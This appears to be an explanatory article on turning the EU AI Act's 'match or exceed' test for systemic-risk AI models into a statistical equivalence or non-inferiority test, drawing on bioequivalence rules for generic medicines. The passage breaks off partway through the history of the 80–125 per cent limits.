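# Testing whether an AI model matches the frontier: lessons from equivalence tests for medicines, medical devices and crops

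## The EU rule on matching the most advanced models, and the parts of a test of sameness

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028. Most of its rules concern AI systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants. One chapter covers the large models that many of these systems run on, and it places extra duties on providers of the most capable ones. To fall into this stricter class, a model must have capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The Act doesn't specify how close a model has to come or how to prove it.

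Regulators in other fields have faced a similar question for decades. The maker of a generic medicine must show that its copy behaves in the body like the original. A company with a new medical device can often reach the US market by comparing it with one already on sale, and developers of genetically modified crops compare theirs with conventional varieties. These procedures differ considerably, and they were designed for products that change more slowly than AI models. No regulator has adopted anything similar for AI capability.

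### Models, benchmarks and training compute

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini are typical examples. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition, however large it is. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company has its headquarters.

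Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would take around 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

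A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be a few hundred exam questions with known solutions, or programming jobs that count as done when the code passes automatic checks. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. The Act relies heavily on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, as a stand-in for the abilities that benchmarks partly measure.

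### Two routes into the stricter class

Under Article 3(64), a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models of that type. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The stricter class consists of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short.

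*Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets out two ways for a model to be classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". No official has to decide this first. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this chapter of the Act. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it takes the view that the extra duties begin as soon as a model meets the condition.

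Paragraph 1(b) requires a decision by the Commission, which can designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model has capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those in paragraph 1(a). Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered users. The Commission has indicated that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. The Annex gives a number for one criterion, presuming high reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The criteria have no weights and no overall pass mark. A model could also qualify through its impact alone, without being as capable as the frontier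 (the most capable models of the day), so the rule can cover more models than a pure test of capability would.

In practice, a model's classification depends mostly on a single compute threshold. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This presumption holds unless the provider gives enough evidence to rebut it. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission estimated that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros and counted only a handful of companies as developers of systemic-risk models.

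EU lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated, so Article 51(3) lets the Commission change it and add benchmarks and indicators as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are binding measures that amend or supplement details of a law. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble and reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

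Once a model is in the class, according to the European Commission, its provider has to evaluate it with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider also has to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. Providers of open-source models are normally exempt from some of the paperwork, but they lose that exemption if their model is in the class.

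### What the comparison leaves open

A lawyer can work with these provisions, but a tester would get stuck almost at once. Suppose three leading models solve 84, 81 and 79 per cent of the tasks on some benchmark, and the candidate model being tested solves 78. The Act sets no margin, so nobody can tell whether a gap of one point, or of six, still counts as a match. It doesn't list reference models either, and the answer may depend on whether the candidate has to match the best of the three or only the weakest. The candidate might have scored 80 on a fresh set of questions, but the Act sets no limit on how often a test may reach the wrong verdict by chance. It also has no protocol for choosing the benchmarks, the number of attempts or the tools the model may use. Finally, the Act refers to "capabilities" in the plural, and it is unclear whether matching in one is enough when a model can lead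 in mathematics and trail in biology.

The European Commission says in paragraph 38 of its guidelines that the level of high-impact capabilities is not fixed and will change over time, as capabilities increase and risks evolve. This seems the only sensible reading of a definition that refers to the most advanced models, and it rules out the simplest test, a fixed pass mark. In the same paragraph, the Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as the same thing as being "amongst the most advanced models", which is a little circular. If a model joins the group by matching it, the next candidate may only have to match the weakest member, unless somebody specifies which models are in the group and on what date.

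Under the guidelines, the Commission will consider in individual cases how far the training compute exceeds the threshold and whatever else bears on capability, including benchmark scores. Two careful officials could weigh the same evidence differently. A provider has to report its compute estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it made the estimate, but there is no comparable requirement of precision for a claim that a model does or does not match the frontier. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

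The comparison is harder still because a provider may have to make it before its model is finished. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing resources in advance, so notification can be due before training ends. The Commission therefore accepts both actual benchmark results and forecasts, such as those extrapolated from how performance grows with scale.

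The notification rule can also miss models below the compute threshold. As the Commission reads the Act, as long as there is no delegated act, developers must notify it only if they cross the threshold or make a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a developer used better algorithms to reach the frontier with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would belong in the stricter class under the definition in Article 3(64), but the developer would have no duty to notify. The Commission would have to find the model and designate it.

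### The position in late 2026

A provider that misjudges whether its model matches the most advanced ones has risked a fine since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's powers over providers took effect. According to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risks, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, still regards technical dialogue with providers as its first tool. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August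 2027 to comply.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act that same summer but left the comparison unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed dozens of other provisions, but not Article 3(64), Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. It also kept the Commission's power to adopt benchmarks, which runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Both institutions have three months to object to each delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. Benchmarks adopted in December 2026 would therefore normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

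Public debate has focused on the compute threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, that it reflected the technology of 2023, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission would not commit to one. Two months earlier, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, though it was uncertain whether this meant the criteria would not be adopted in 2026. A higher threshold would reduce the number of models that the law presumes to match the frontier, but it would not provide a way to check whether a particular model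 does.

The Commission appears to have used neither its power to adopt benchmarks nor its power to designate models. Its announcement of the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes the scientific panel of 60 experts, a new lead scientific adviser and several complaint tools, but mentions no delegated act on benchmarks and no designated model. The Commission has done preparatory work. For example, its Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) coordinated expert reports on how to categorise models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, so a technical standard is unlikely to settle the matter soon either.

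### Five parts of any test of sameness

The same pieces can be missing from claims about ordinary purchases. For example, a school that buys torch batteries might hear from a new supplier that a cheaper brand "lasts just as long".

Somebody has to turn that phrase into a hypothesis, a claim that a trial could prove wrong. The phrase allows more than one hypothesis. The school might want batteries that last neither much less nor much longer than the old ones, or it might only care that they are not noticeably worse.

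The next part is the margin, the largest difference the school is prepared to ignore. If the old batteries last ten hours, a loss of ten minutes hardly matters, but a loss of two hours does. Where to set the margin between those depends on what the torches are for, so measuring the batteries can't determine it. The school should set the margin before the trial, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose one just wide enough to include the result.

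The reference is what the tested product is compared with. A description like "our usual battery" is ambiguous if the manufacturer changes the contents or sells three versions under one name. This problem is acute for AI because the most advanced model in spring may not be the most advanced by autumn.

Evidence covers the trial: how many batteries of each brand to test, in which torches, at what temperature, and how to allow for differences in battery life within the same packet. The school would learn very little from testing two of each brand, even if the averages were identical.

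The last part is the burden of proof, the rule on who must supply the evidence and who loses if it falls short. An unclear trial means no sale if the supplier has to prove that the cheap batteries are as good, but the school ends up using them if it has to prove that they are worse. The battery supplier, like the maker of a generic medicine, wants the products to be found the same. The provider of an AI model takes on extra duties if its model is found to match the most advanced ones, so the company that knows most about the model has a reason to prefer evidence of a difference.

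## Turning "match or exceed" into a statistical test

A benchmark contains only a few of the questions it could have included. A model that solves 78 per cent of them might have solved 75 or 81 per cent of another, equally hard set, so any gap between two models is partly luck. Suppose a candidate model scores 78 per cent, a single reference model scores 80 per cent, and a regulator has set the equivalence margin at 5 percentage points. Whether these scores count as a match depends mostly on how many questions the testers used and which hypothesis they set out to reject.

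### Confidence intervals and the two kinds of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. Testers would like to know what share of the whole pool a model would solve. The standard error (SE) describes how far a score typically lands from that share through the luck of the draw. When every answer is either right or wrong, the formula is

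SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. A score of 78 per cent has a standard error of 2.9 points on 200 questions and 0.9 points on 2,000. Ten times as many questions reduce the error only about threefold, because n is under a square root.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 78 per cent on 200 questions gives an interval from 72.3 to 83.7 per cent. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true share. The 90 per cent interval extends only 1.645 standard errors each way, so it misses the true share more often, falling too high about 5 per cent of the time and too low about 5 per cent of the time.

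If two models answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). With 200 questions each, if the candidate scores 78 per cent and the reference 80, the difference has a standard error of 4.1 points and a 95 per cent interval from −10.0 to +6.0. The candidate could be much worse than the reference, or somewhat better. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, reports that a gap of two points is frequently within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

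Testers can make the error of declaring a match when the candidate falls short by more than the margin, or the error of failing to establish a match that exists. Which error they control most strictly depends on their null hypothesis, the claim they hold to until the data overturn it. Helmut Schütz, in a guide for BEBAC, a consultancy on bioequivalence studies, compares this with a criminal trial, where the court presumes innocence because it considers a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. In a study of a generic medicine, the null hypothesis is that the two products differ. The agency caps the chance of wrongly declaring them equivalent, commonly at 5 per cent. The company then makes the study large enough that its power, the chance of showing an equivalence that exists, is usually 80 to 90 per cent.

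Limiting the chance of wrongly finding two products equivalent protects patients from a bad copy. In a parity test for AI, the same limit would protect the provider of a weaker model from duties meant for the frontier, and the public would bear the risk that the test misses a model that does match the frontier.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

The most familiar statistical test has the opposite null hypothesis, that there is no difference at all. Researchers reject it if a gap as large as the one they observed would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. If they can't reject it, the two things may be alike, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to tell them apart. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that researchers can't tell which is true from a non-significant result alone.

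Suppose one model solves 35 of 50 questions and another solves 40 of a different 50. The first model scores 10 points lower, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −27 to +7, so the difference is not significant. An official who took this as proof of a match could declare that almost any model matches the frontier by asking few enough questions. With 5,000 questions each, a gap between 78 and 80 per cent would be significant, and the same official would have to conclude that the models differ. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in large projects that repeat earlier experiments. Some of these projects counted a repeat as a success if both it and the original experiment gave non-significant results, which researchers can almost always achieve with small enough samples.

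The mistake is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* summarises a survey by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant, and only 23 per cent of the reports used a suitable test with a margin set in advance. Claims about AI models have a similar weakness. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a version shrunk to run more cheaply, performs as well as the original. None of the claims included a margin stated in advance.

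Medicines researchers once tried to fix the difference test by adding an estimate of its power. Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined this practice in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. The power approach had been standard in studies comparing how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream from two formulations. An analyst first tested for any difference at the 5 per cent level. If the result was not significant, the analyst estimated how likely the study would have been to detect a difference as large as the margin, and declared the products equivalent if that estimate was at least 80 per cent.

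This approach penalises precise studies. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and a small study finds a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6. The difference is not significant and the estimated power is sufficient, so the analyst declares equivalence. If a more precise study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference is significant and the analyst can no longer declare equivalence.

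### The two one-sided tests

Schuirmann compared the power approach with the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), now the standard equivalence test. It starts from the assumption that the products differ by at least the margin, and splits that assumption into two null hypotheses. For AI models, D would be the candidate's true score minus the reference's, and m the margin:

- "Too low": D ≤ −m, so the candidate is worse by the margin or more.
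- "Too high": D ≥ +m, so the candidate is better by the margin or more.

The testers fix m before they see any data. They then measure the difference d between the two scores and its standard error, and calculate two ratios:

(d + m) / SE for "too low", and (m − d) / SE for "too high"

With a large sample, the testers reject each hypothesis at the 5 per cent level if its ratio exceeds 1.645. The threshold is somewhat higher with a small sample, because the estimate of the standard error is less reliable. The testers declare equivalence only if they reject both hypotheses.

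Using two tests at 5 per cent each keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to at most 5 per cent, not 10, because a true difference can't be too low and too high at once. If the candidate is too low, the testers can declare it equivalent only by wrongly rejecting "too low", which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (Li, Sinks and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result behind this argument.

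The testers can reach the same result more simply by drawing the 90 per cent confidence interval around the observed difference and declaring equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −m and +m. The level is 90 rather than 95 per cent because the interval leaves out 5 per cent on each side, which matches the 5 per cent level of each test. For generic medicines, regulators apply the rule to a ratio instead of a difference, with limits of 80 and 125 per cent.

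TOST gives more sensible results for Schuirmann's two studies. In both, the observed difference of 10 units is 10 units below the margin of 20. In the study with a standard error of 6, that gap is only 1.67 standard errors, less than the 1.81 required for a study of this size, so the analyst can't declare equivalence. In the study with a standard error of 2, the gap is 5 standard errors, so the products pass.

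Schuirmann also calculated how often each method would declare equivalence when the true difference was exactly as large as the margin. The power approach's worst-case rate was 6 per cent in a small study (10 degrees of freedom, for example 12 subjects who each took both products), rising to almost 12 per cent at 100 degrees of freedom and towards 20 per cent beyond that. TOST never exceeded the 5 per cent the analyst had chosen. In very precise studies, the power approach almost never passed products whose true difference was about 60 per cent of the margin, although they were well within it. In some studies of middling precision, it was more likely than TOST to pass equivalent products, but only where its rate of false equivalence was above 5 per cent. When Schuirmann allowed TOST a similar error rate, TOST did at least as well across the whole range.

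### Where the procedure is weak

TOST has little power when the data are noisy. Two identical models that each score around 80 per cent on separate sets of 200 questions would have practically no chance of passing with a 5-point margin, because the 90 per cent interval for the difference would be about 13 points wide and would have to fit into a band 10 points wide. Statisticians call a test biased if its chance of detecting true equivalence can fall below the rate at which it is allowed to declare equivalence falsely. *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem* (Brown, Hwang and Munk, 1997) showed that TOST is biased in this sense and that its power falls to zero as the noise grows, even for identical products.

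Brown and colleagues constructed an alternative to TOST that keeps the same cap on the chance of falsely declaring equivalence and always has at least as much power. In one fairly noisy setting, it was almost twice as likely as TOST to declare identical products equivalent. The gain was negligible where TOST already had more than 80 per cent power, which they noted is often the case in well-designed studies.

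A regulator might also find the alternative hard to defend because, whatever the observed difference, it can find equivalence if the data are noisy enough. Schuirmann had objected to the same feature in an earlier proposal by Hauck and Anderson. Under that proposal, a study with almost no evidence against "too low" (p = 0.44) or "too high" (p = 0.40) could still establish equivalence with p = 0.04, because the method subtracts one p-value from the other. Brown and colleagues were not convinced that this feature disqualifies a test, but they offered trimmed versions for people who dislike it. For AI models, it seems better to keep the simple procedure and use more test questions, since a test that a model could pass because of noisy data would lead to arguments about method between the provider and the regulator.

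No choice of formula protects against a badly run test. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, warns that delivering treatments poorly can hide real differences and make a trial more likely to find them equivalent. A clinic that delivers both an excellent and a mediocre therapy badly may get similar results from each. Faulty marking could have the same effect in AI testing. If software rejected half of all correct answers, scores of 80 and 70 per cent would become 40 and 35, halving the gap. Errors of this size do occur. In a small experiment, Singh changed only the filter that extracts a model's final answer from its text, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23 to 57 per cent.

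### Why "match or exceed" needs a one-sided test

A model that is clearly better than the reference would fail an equivalence test. If a candidate scored 92 per cent against the reference's 80, the testers could not reject the hypothesis that its score was too far above the reference's, so they could not declare equivalence. A provider could then leave the stricter class by building a model more capable than any other on the market. The AI Act's wording rules this out, because the word "exceed" removes the upper limit.

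That leaves a non-inferiority test, which keeps the "too low" hypothesis and drops the other. The testers only have to show that D is greater than −m. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, describes it as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants for the same power. A non-inferiority test also avoids the bias that Brown and colleagues found, because identical models always have more than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

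The Act's separate rule on designation is less clear. Its word "equivalent" more plausibly means "at least equivalent", although a statistician might take it to require limits on both sides. Designation is meant to complement the compute threshold, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* on the Commission's website, and it would make little sense to exempt a model for being too capable.

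The test needs a margin, or allowed shortfall, even though a provider might object that "match" allows none. Without a margin, the testers would have to prove that the candidate is at least as good as the reference, and a candidate exactly as good would pass only 5 per cent of the time, whether it answered 200 questions or 2 million. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, notes that showing exact equivalence would take an infinite sample, which is why investigators choose a margin. A regulator could avoid the margin by presuming a match unless somebody disproves it, but that would also change the burden of proof.

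Regulators usually set a stricter error rate for non-inferiority trials than for generic medicines. The European Medicines Agency, or EMA, recommends specifying the margin in the trial protocol and checking that a two-sided 95 per cent interval lies entirely on the acceptable side of it, which allows an error rate of 2.5 per cent instead of 5. Some AI researchers have adopted the same convention. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, counts one method as non-inferior to another if the 95 per cent interval rules out a loss of 2 points or more. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, also recommends 95 per cent intervals for equivalence. A parity test could use either error rate, provided the regulator chooses it before the results come in.

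### Three possible outcomes

A non-inferiority test with a 90 per cent interval can end in three ways:

- **Shown to match:** the whole interval is above −m. The candidate may be slightly worse than the reference, but the data rule out a shortfall as large as the margin.
- **Shown to fall short:** the whole interval is below −m. Even the most favourable value in the interval is too low.
- **Inconclusive:** −m is inside the interval, so the data rule out neither a match nor a shortfall.

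Each of the two firm verdicts has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the true difference were exactly −m, the result would be inconclusive about 90 per cent of the time, however large the test. An inconclusive result is therefore not a finding that the candidate falls short, and the law would have to specify who loses when the result is inconclusive.

Even a large observed gap can be inconclusive. If a candidate scores 70 per cent and the reference scores 80 per cent, on 200 separate questions each, the 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from −17.1 to −2.9 percentage points, which includes the margin of −5. With 2,000 questions each, the interval runs from −12.2 to −7.8, entirely below the margin, so the candidate has clearly fallen short.

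Inconclusive results would probably be common if regulators relied on existing test records. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and applied a two-sided margin of 2 points. For older models compressed by volunteers, 69 per cent of comparisons showed neither equivalence nor a detectable difference. The share was 78 per cent for newer models from a professional vendor, although these stayed much closer to their originals. A margin of 5 points would settle more cases, but models from different companies differ more from each other than a model does from its compressed copy.

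### The candidate at 78 and the reference at 80

With 200 separate questions for each model, the observed difference is −2 points and the standard error is 4.07. The 90 per cent interval is −2 ± 1.645 × 4.07, or from −8.7 to +4.7. It includes −5, so the result is inconclusive. In TOST, the ratio for "too low" is 3 / 4.07 = 0.74, far below the 1.645 needed to reject it. The ratio for "too high" is 7 / 4.07 = 1.72, just enough to reject "too high". The testers have ruled out that the candidate is 5 or more points better, which "match or exceed" doesn't require them to do, but not that it is 5 or more points worse.

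With the same scores but 2,000 questions each, the standard error falls to 1.29 and the interval runs from −4.1 to +0.1. The whole interval is above −5, so the candidate is shown to match. It would also pass under EMA's stricter convention, because the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is −4.5.

### How many questions a test needs

Testers can estimate the size of a test in advance. For a non-inferiority test with separate questions, each model needs roughly

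n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (m − g)²

questions. Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected scores as fractions, m is the margin and g is the amount by which the candidate truly trails the reference. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent error rate, and 0.84 from the aim of 80 per cent power. If both models would truly score 80 per cent, so that g is zero, a 5-point margin requires about 790 questions for each. With a margin of 2.5 points the number is about 3,170, because halving the margin quadruples it.

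The true gap affects the number of questions needed just as much. A candidate that trails by 2 points needs about 2,280 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of being shown to match. With 2,000 questions the chance is about 75 per cent, and with 200 it is 18 per cent. A candidate that trails by 4 points needs around 21,000 questions for the same 80 per cent chance. Models close to the boundary are the hardest to classify, so a provider that wanted to stay out of the class would have good reason to aim for that region.

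A two-sided equivalence test needs more questions than a non-inferiority test because it can fail on either side. If the models are truly equal, 1.28 replaces 0.84 in the formula and the requirement rises from about 790 to 1,100. Singh presents sample sizes for equivalence tests but calculates them with 0.84, so they are the right sizes for a non-inferiority test, and a two-sided test would need nearly 40 per cent more questions to reach the same power.

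All these figures hold only if the questions are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller measured the effect on a reading test called DROP, which has 9,622 questions but only 588 groups. The correct standard error was about three times as large as the one from the simple formula, which makes DROP only about as precise as a test with a tenth as many independent questions.

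### Giving both models the same questions

The cheapest way to narrow the interval is usually to give both models the same questions. When the sets are separate, one model may get an easier set by chance. When the questions are the same, an unusually hard one tends to lower both scores and has little effect on the difference. Testers can then ignore every question that both models get right or both get wrong, and look only at those where they disagree. The standard error becomes

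SE = √((q − d²) / n)

where q is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right.

Suppose the candidate alone solves 7 per cent of the questions and the reference alone solves 9 per cent, which makes q 16 per cent and leaves the difference at −2 points. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 33 per cent of questions at these scores, and using the same questions for both would not reduce the standard error. But models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance (the square of the standard error) is about half of what separate questions would give. The example fits that pattern, since 16 per cent is about half of 33 per cent.

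| Questions for each model | 90 per cent interval | Result with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200, separate | −8.7 to +4.7 | Inconclusive |
| 200, the same | −6.6 to +2.6 | Inconclusive |
| 2,000, separate | −4.1 to +0.1 | Shown to match |
| 2,000, the same | −3.5 to −0.5 | Shown to match |

In the last row, the whole interval is below zero, so the candidate is demonstrably weaker than the reference, but it still counts as a match because the shortfall is smaller than the margin. Any rule with a margin has this consequence. For example, *NOLLI* (2026) tested language models on puzzles in Korean and English and allowed a margin of 10 points. All 12 models in the analysis passed the equivalence test, although four showed a detectable gap between the languages, of at most 4.8 points. The paper called these results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

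Having the models attempt each question repeatedly can narrow the interval further. A language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and Wang found that this variation usually adds more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50 per cent must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant if testers treat their results as separate samples. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. Even a perfectly measured score on 164 problems leaves some doubt about how a model would do on others.

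The saving from shared questions depends on how often the models disagree, which can't be guessed from how hard the benchmark is. In Singh's records, compressed models and their originals disagreed on 14 per cent of questions in MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, but only 5 per cent in GPQA, a harder science test. At a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,164 questions for MMLU and 749 for GPQA. Rival frontier models would probably disagree more often, so a regulator would have to measure the rate for the models it is comparing.

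To do this, the regulator needs both models' results for each question, because two published percentages don't show on which questions the models' results differed. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with question-by-question results for the tasks it rested on. A regulator with only the two published scores would have to treat them as separate samples and accept the wider interval, even if both companies had used the same questions.

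## Generic medicines: where the 80-125 percent margin comes from

A statistical test can show that a difference is smaller than a margin, but someone has to choose the margin first. For most generic medicines, regulators require the copy to deliver between 80 and 125 per cent as much drug to the bloodstream as the original, with an allowance for chance. The lower limit comes from a medical judgement, and the upper limit is its reciprocal, 1/0.80.

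### Blood levels instead of clinical effects

Two tablets with the same dose of the same active ingredient can behave differently in the body, because manufacturers choose their own fillers, coatings and processes. *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States* describes a 1967 scandal over generic versions of the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Some patients had no trace of the drug in their blood, because the coating on some tablets kept it from dissolving in the gut. Senn (2001), in *Statistical issues in bioequivalance*, mentions a trial of two dry powders containing the asthma drug formoterol. The same company had developed both, but their potency differed fourfold, which surprised the trial's designers.

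Showing that two tablets have the same effect on patients would take a very large trial, so regulators compare drug levels in the blood instead. Two products with the same active ingredient are bioequivalent if, after the same dose, their rate and extent of absorption differ by no more than limits fixed in advance.

Researchers take repeated blood samples after a dose and plot the drug's concentration against time. The area under this curve (AUC) measures total exposure, and its highest point (Cmax) is the peak concentration. Davit, Nwakama and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs*, give the formula for total exposure:

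AUC = F × D / (V × k)

Here F is the fraction of the dose that the body absorbs, D the dose, V the volume through which the drug appears to spread, and k the rate at which the body removes it. When the same person takes both products, D is the same and V and k should hardly change, so the ratio of the two AUCs is roughly the ratio of the fractions absorbed.

The FDA doesn't require the maker of a generic to repeat the original drug's clinical trials, which have already shown that the ingredient is safe and effective once it is in the blood. The agency assumes that any product that leads to the same blood concentrations at the same rate will have the same effect.

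Cmax is the weaker of the two measures. It is meant to indicate how fast the body absorbs the drug, but it responds little to changes in that speed and partly reflects the total amount absorbed. BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence* describes an alternative, Cmax divided by AUC, which is less biased and much less variable, but no guideline has adopted it.

### The crossover trial

The FDA's *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), which covers ordinary tablets and capsules, recommends a randomised crossover trial. Each volunteer takes a single dose of each product, in random order. The wait between doses should be at least five half-lives, so that the first dose has left the body. A half-life is the time it takes for the drug's concentration to fall by half. Because each volunteer takes both products, differences between people largely cancel out,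 just as differences between questions do when two AI models answer the same ones.

The volunteers are normally healthy adults, because illness can change how people absorb a drug, and this variation would make a difference between the tablets harder to detect. At least 12 volunteers must provide usable data, and most studies enrol 24 to 36. The company must choose its statistical model in advance and can't discard a volunteer's results merely because they are extreme.

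### Why the limits are 80 and 125

For both AUC and Cmax, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must lie within 80.00 to 125.00 per cent. This is the two one-sided tests procedure applied to a ratio. One test checks that the generic delivers at most 20 per cent less than the original, and the other checks that the original delivers at most 20 per cent less than the generic. The second test gives the upper limit of 125 per cent, because if the original delivers 80 units and the generic 100, the original is 20 per cent lower and the ratio of generic to original is 100/80.

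The two limits are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223 and that of 1.25 is +0.223, so both are the same distance from zero, the value for a perfect match. Logarithms also turn the multiplication and division in the AUC formula into addition and subtraction, which the usual statistical models require. Drug levels tend to be skewed by a few very high values, and logarithms reduce the skew. Analysts average the logarithms and convert the result back to get a geometric mean.

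Suppose 24 volunteers try generic A, and its geometric mean AUC is 92 per cent of the original's. The logarithm of 0.92 is −0.083. If the standard error on the log scale is 0.04, the 90 per cent interval is −0.083 ± 1.717 × 0.04, where 1.717 replaces the usual 1.645 because the trial is small. That gives −0.152 to −0.015, or 85.9 to 98.5 per cent of the original's AUC. Generic A passes, although the volunteers clearly absorbed slightly less from it.

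Generic B averages 93 per cent, a little closer to the original. But the volunteers' levels fluctuate much more from one dose to the next, and the standard error is 0.10. The interval runs from 78.3 to 110.4 per cent, so generic B fails, although the result is only inconclusive. If the company repeated the trial with 48 volunteers and found the same average and fluctuation, the interval would run from 82.6 to 104.7 per cent and generic B would pass.

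Davit and colleagues point out that a generic whose true average was near either limit would almost always fail, because part of its interval would fall outside. Products whose averages differ from the original's by more than 12 or 13 per cent are unlikely to pass. People often misread the rule as letting generics differ from the original by any amount from −20 to +25 per cent.

### How regulators arrived at 20 per cent

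The 20 per cent figure predates the statistical methods now used with it. In the early 1970s, the FDA required only that a generic's average AUC be within 20 per cent of the approved product's. Analysts at first measured AUC by plotting the curve on special paper, cutting it out and weighing it. According to BEBAC, the agency then tried several ways of allowing for chance, including the power approach, which Schuirmann later showed to be unsound.

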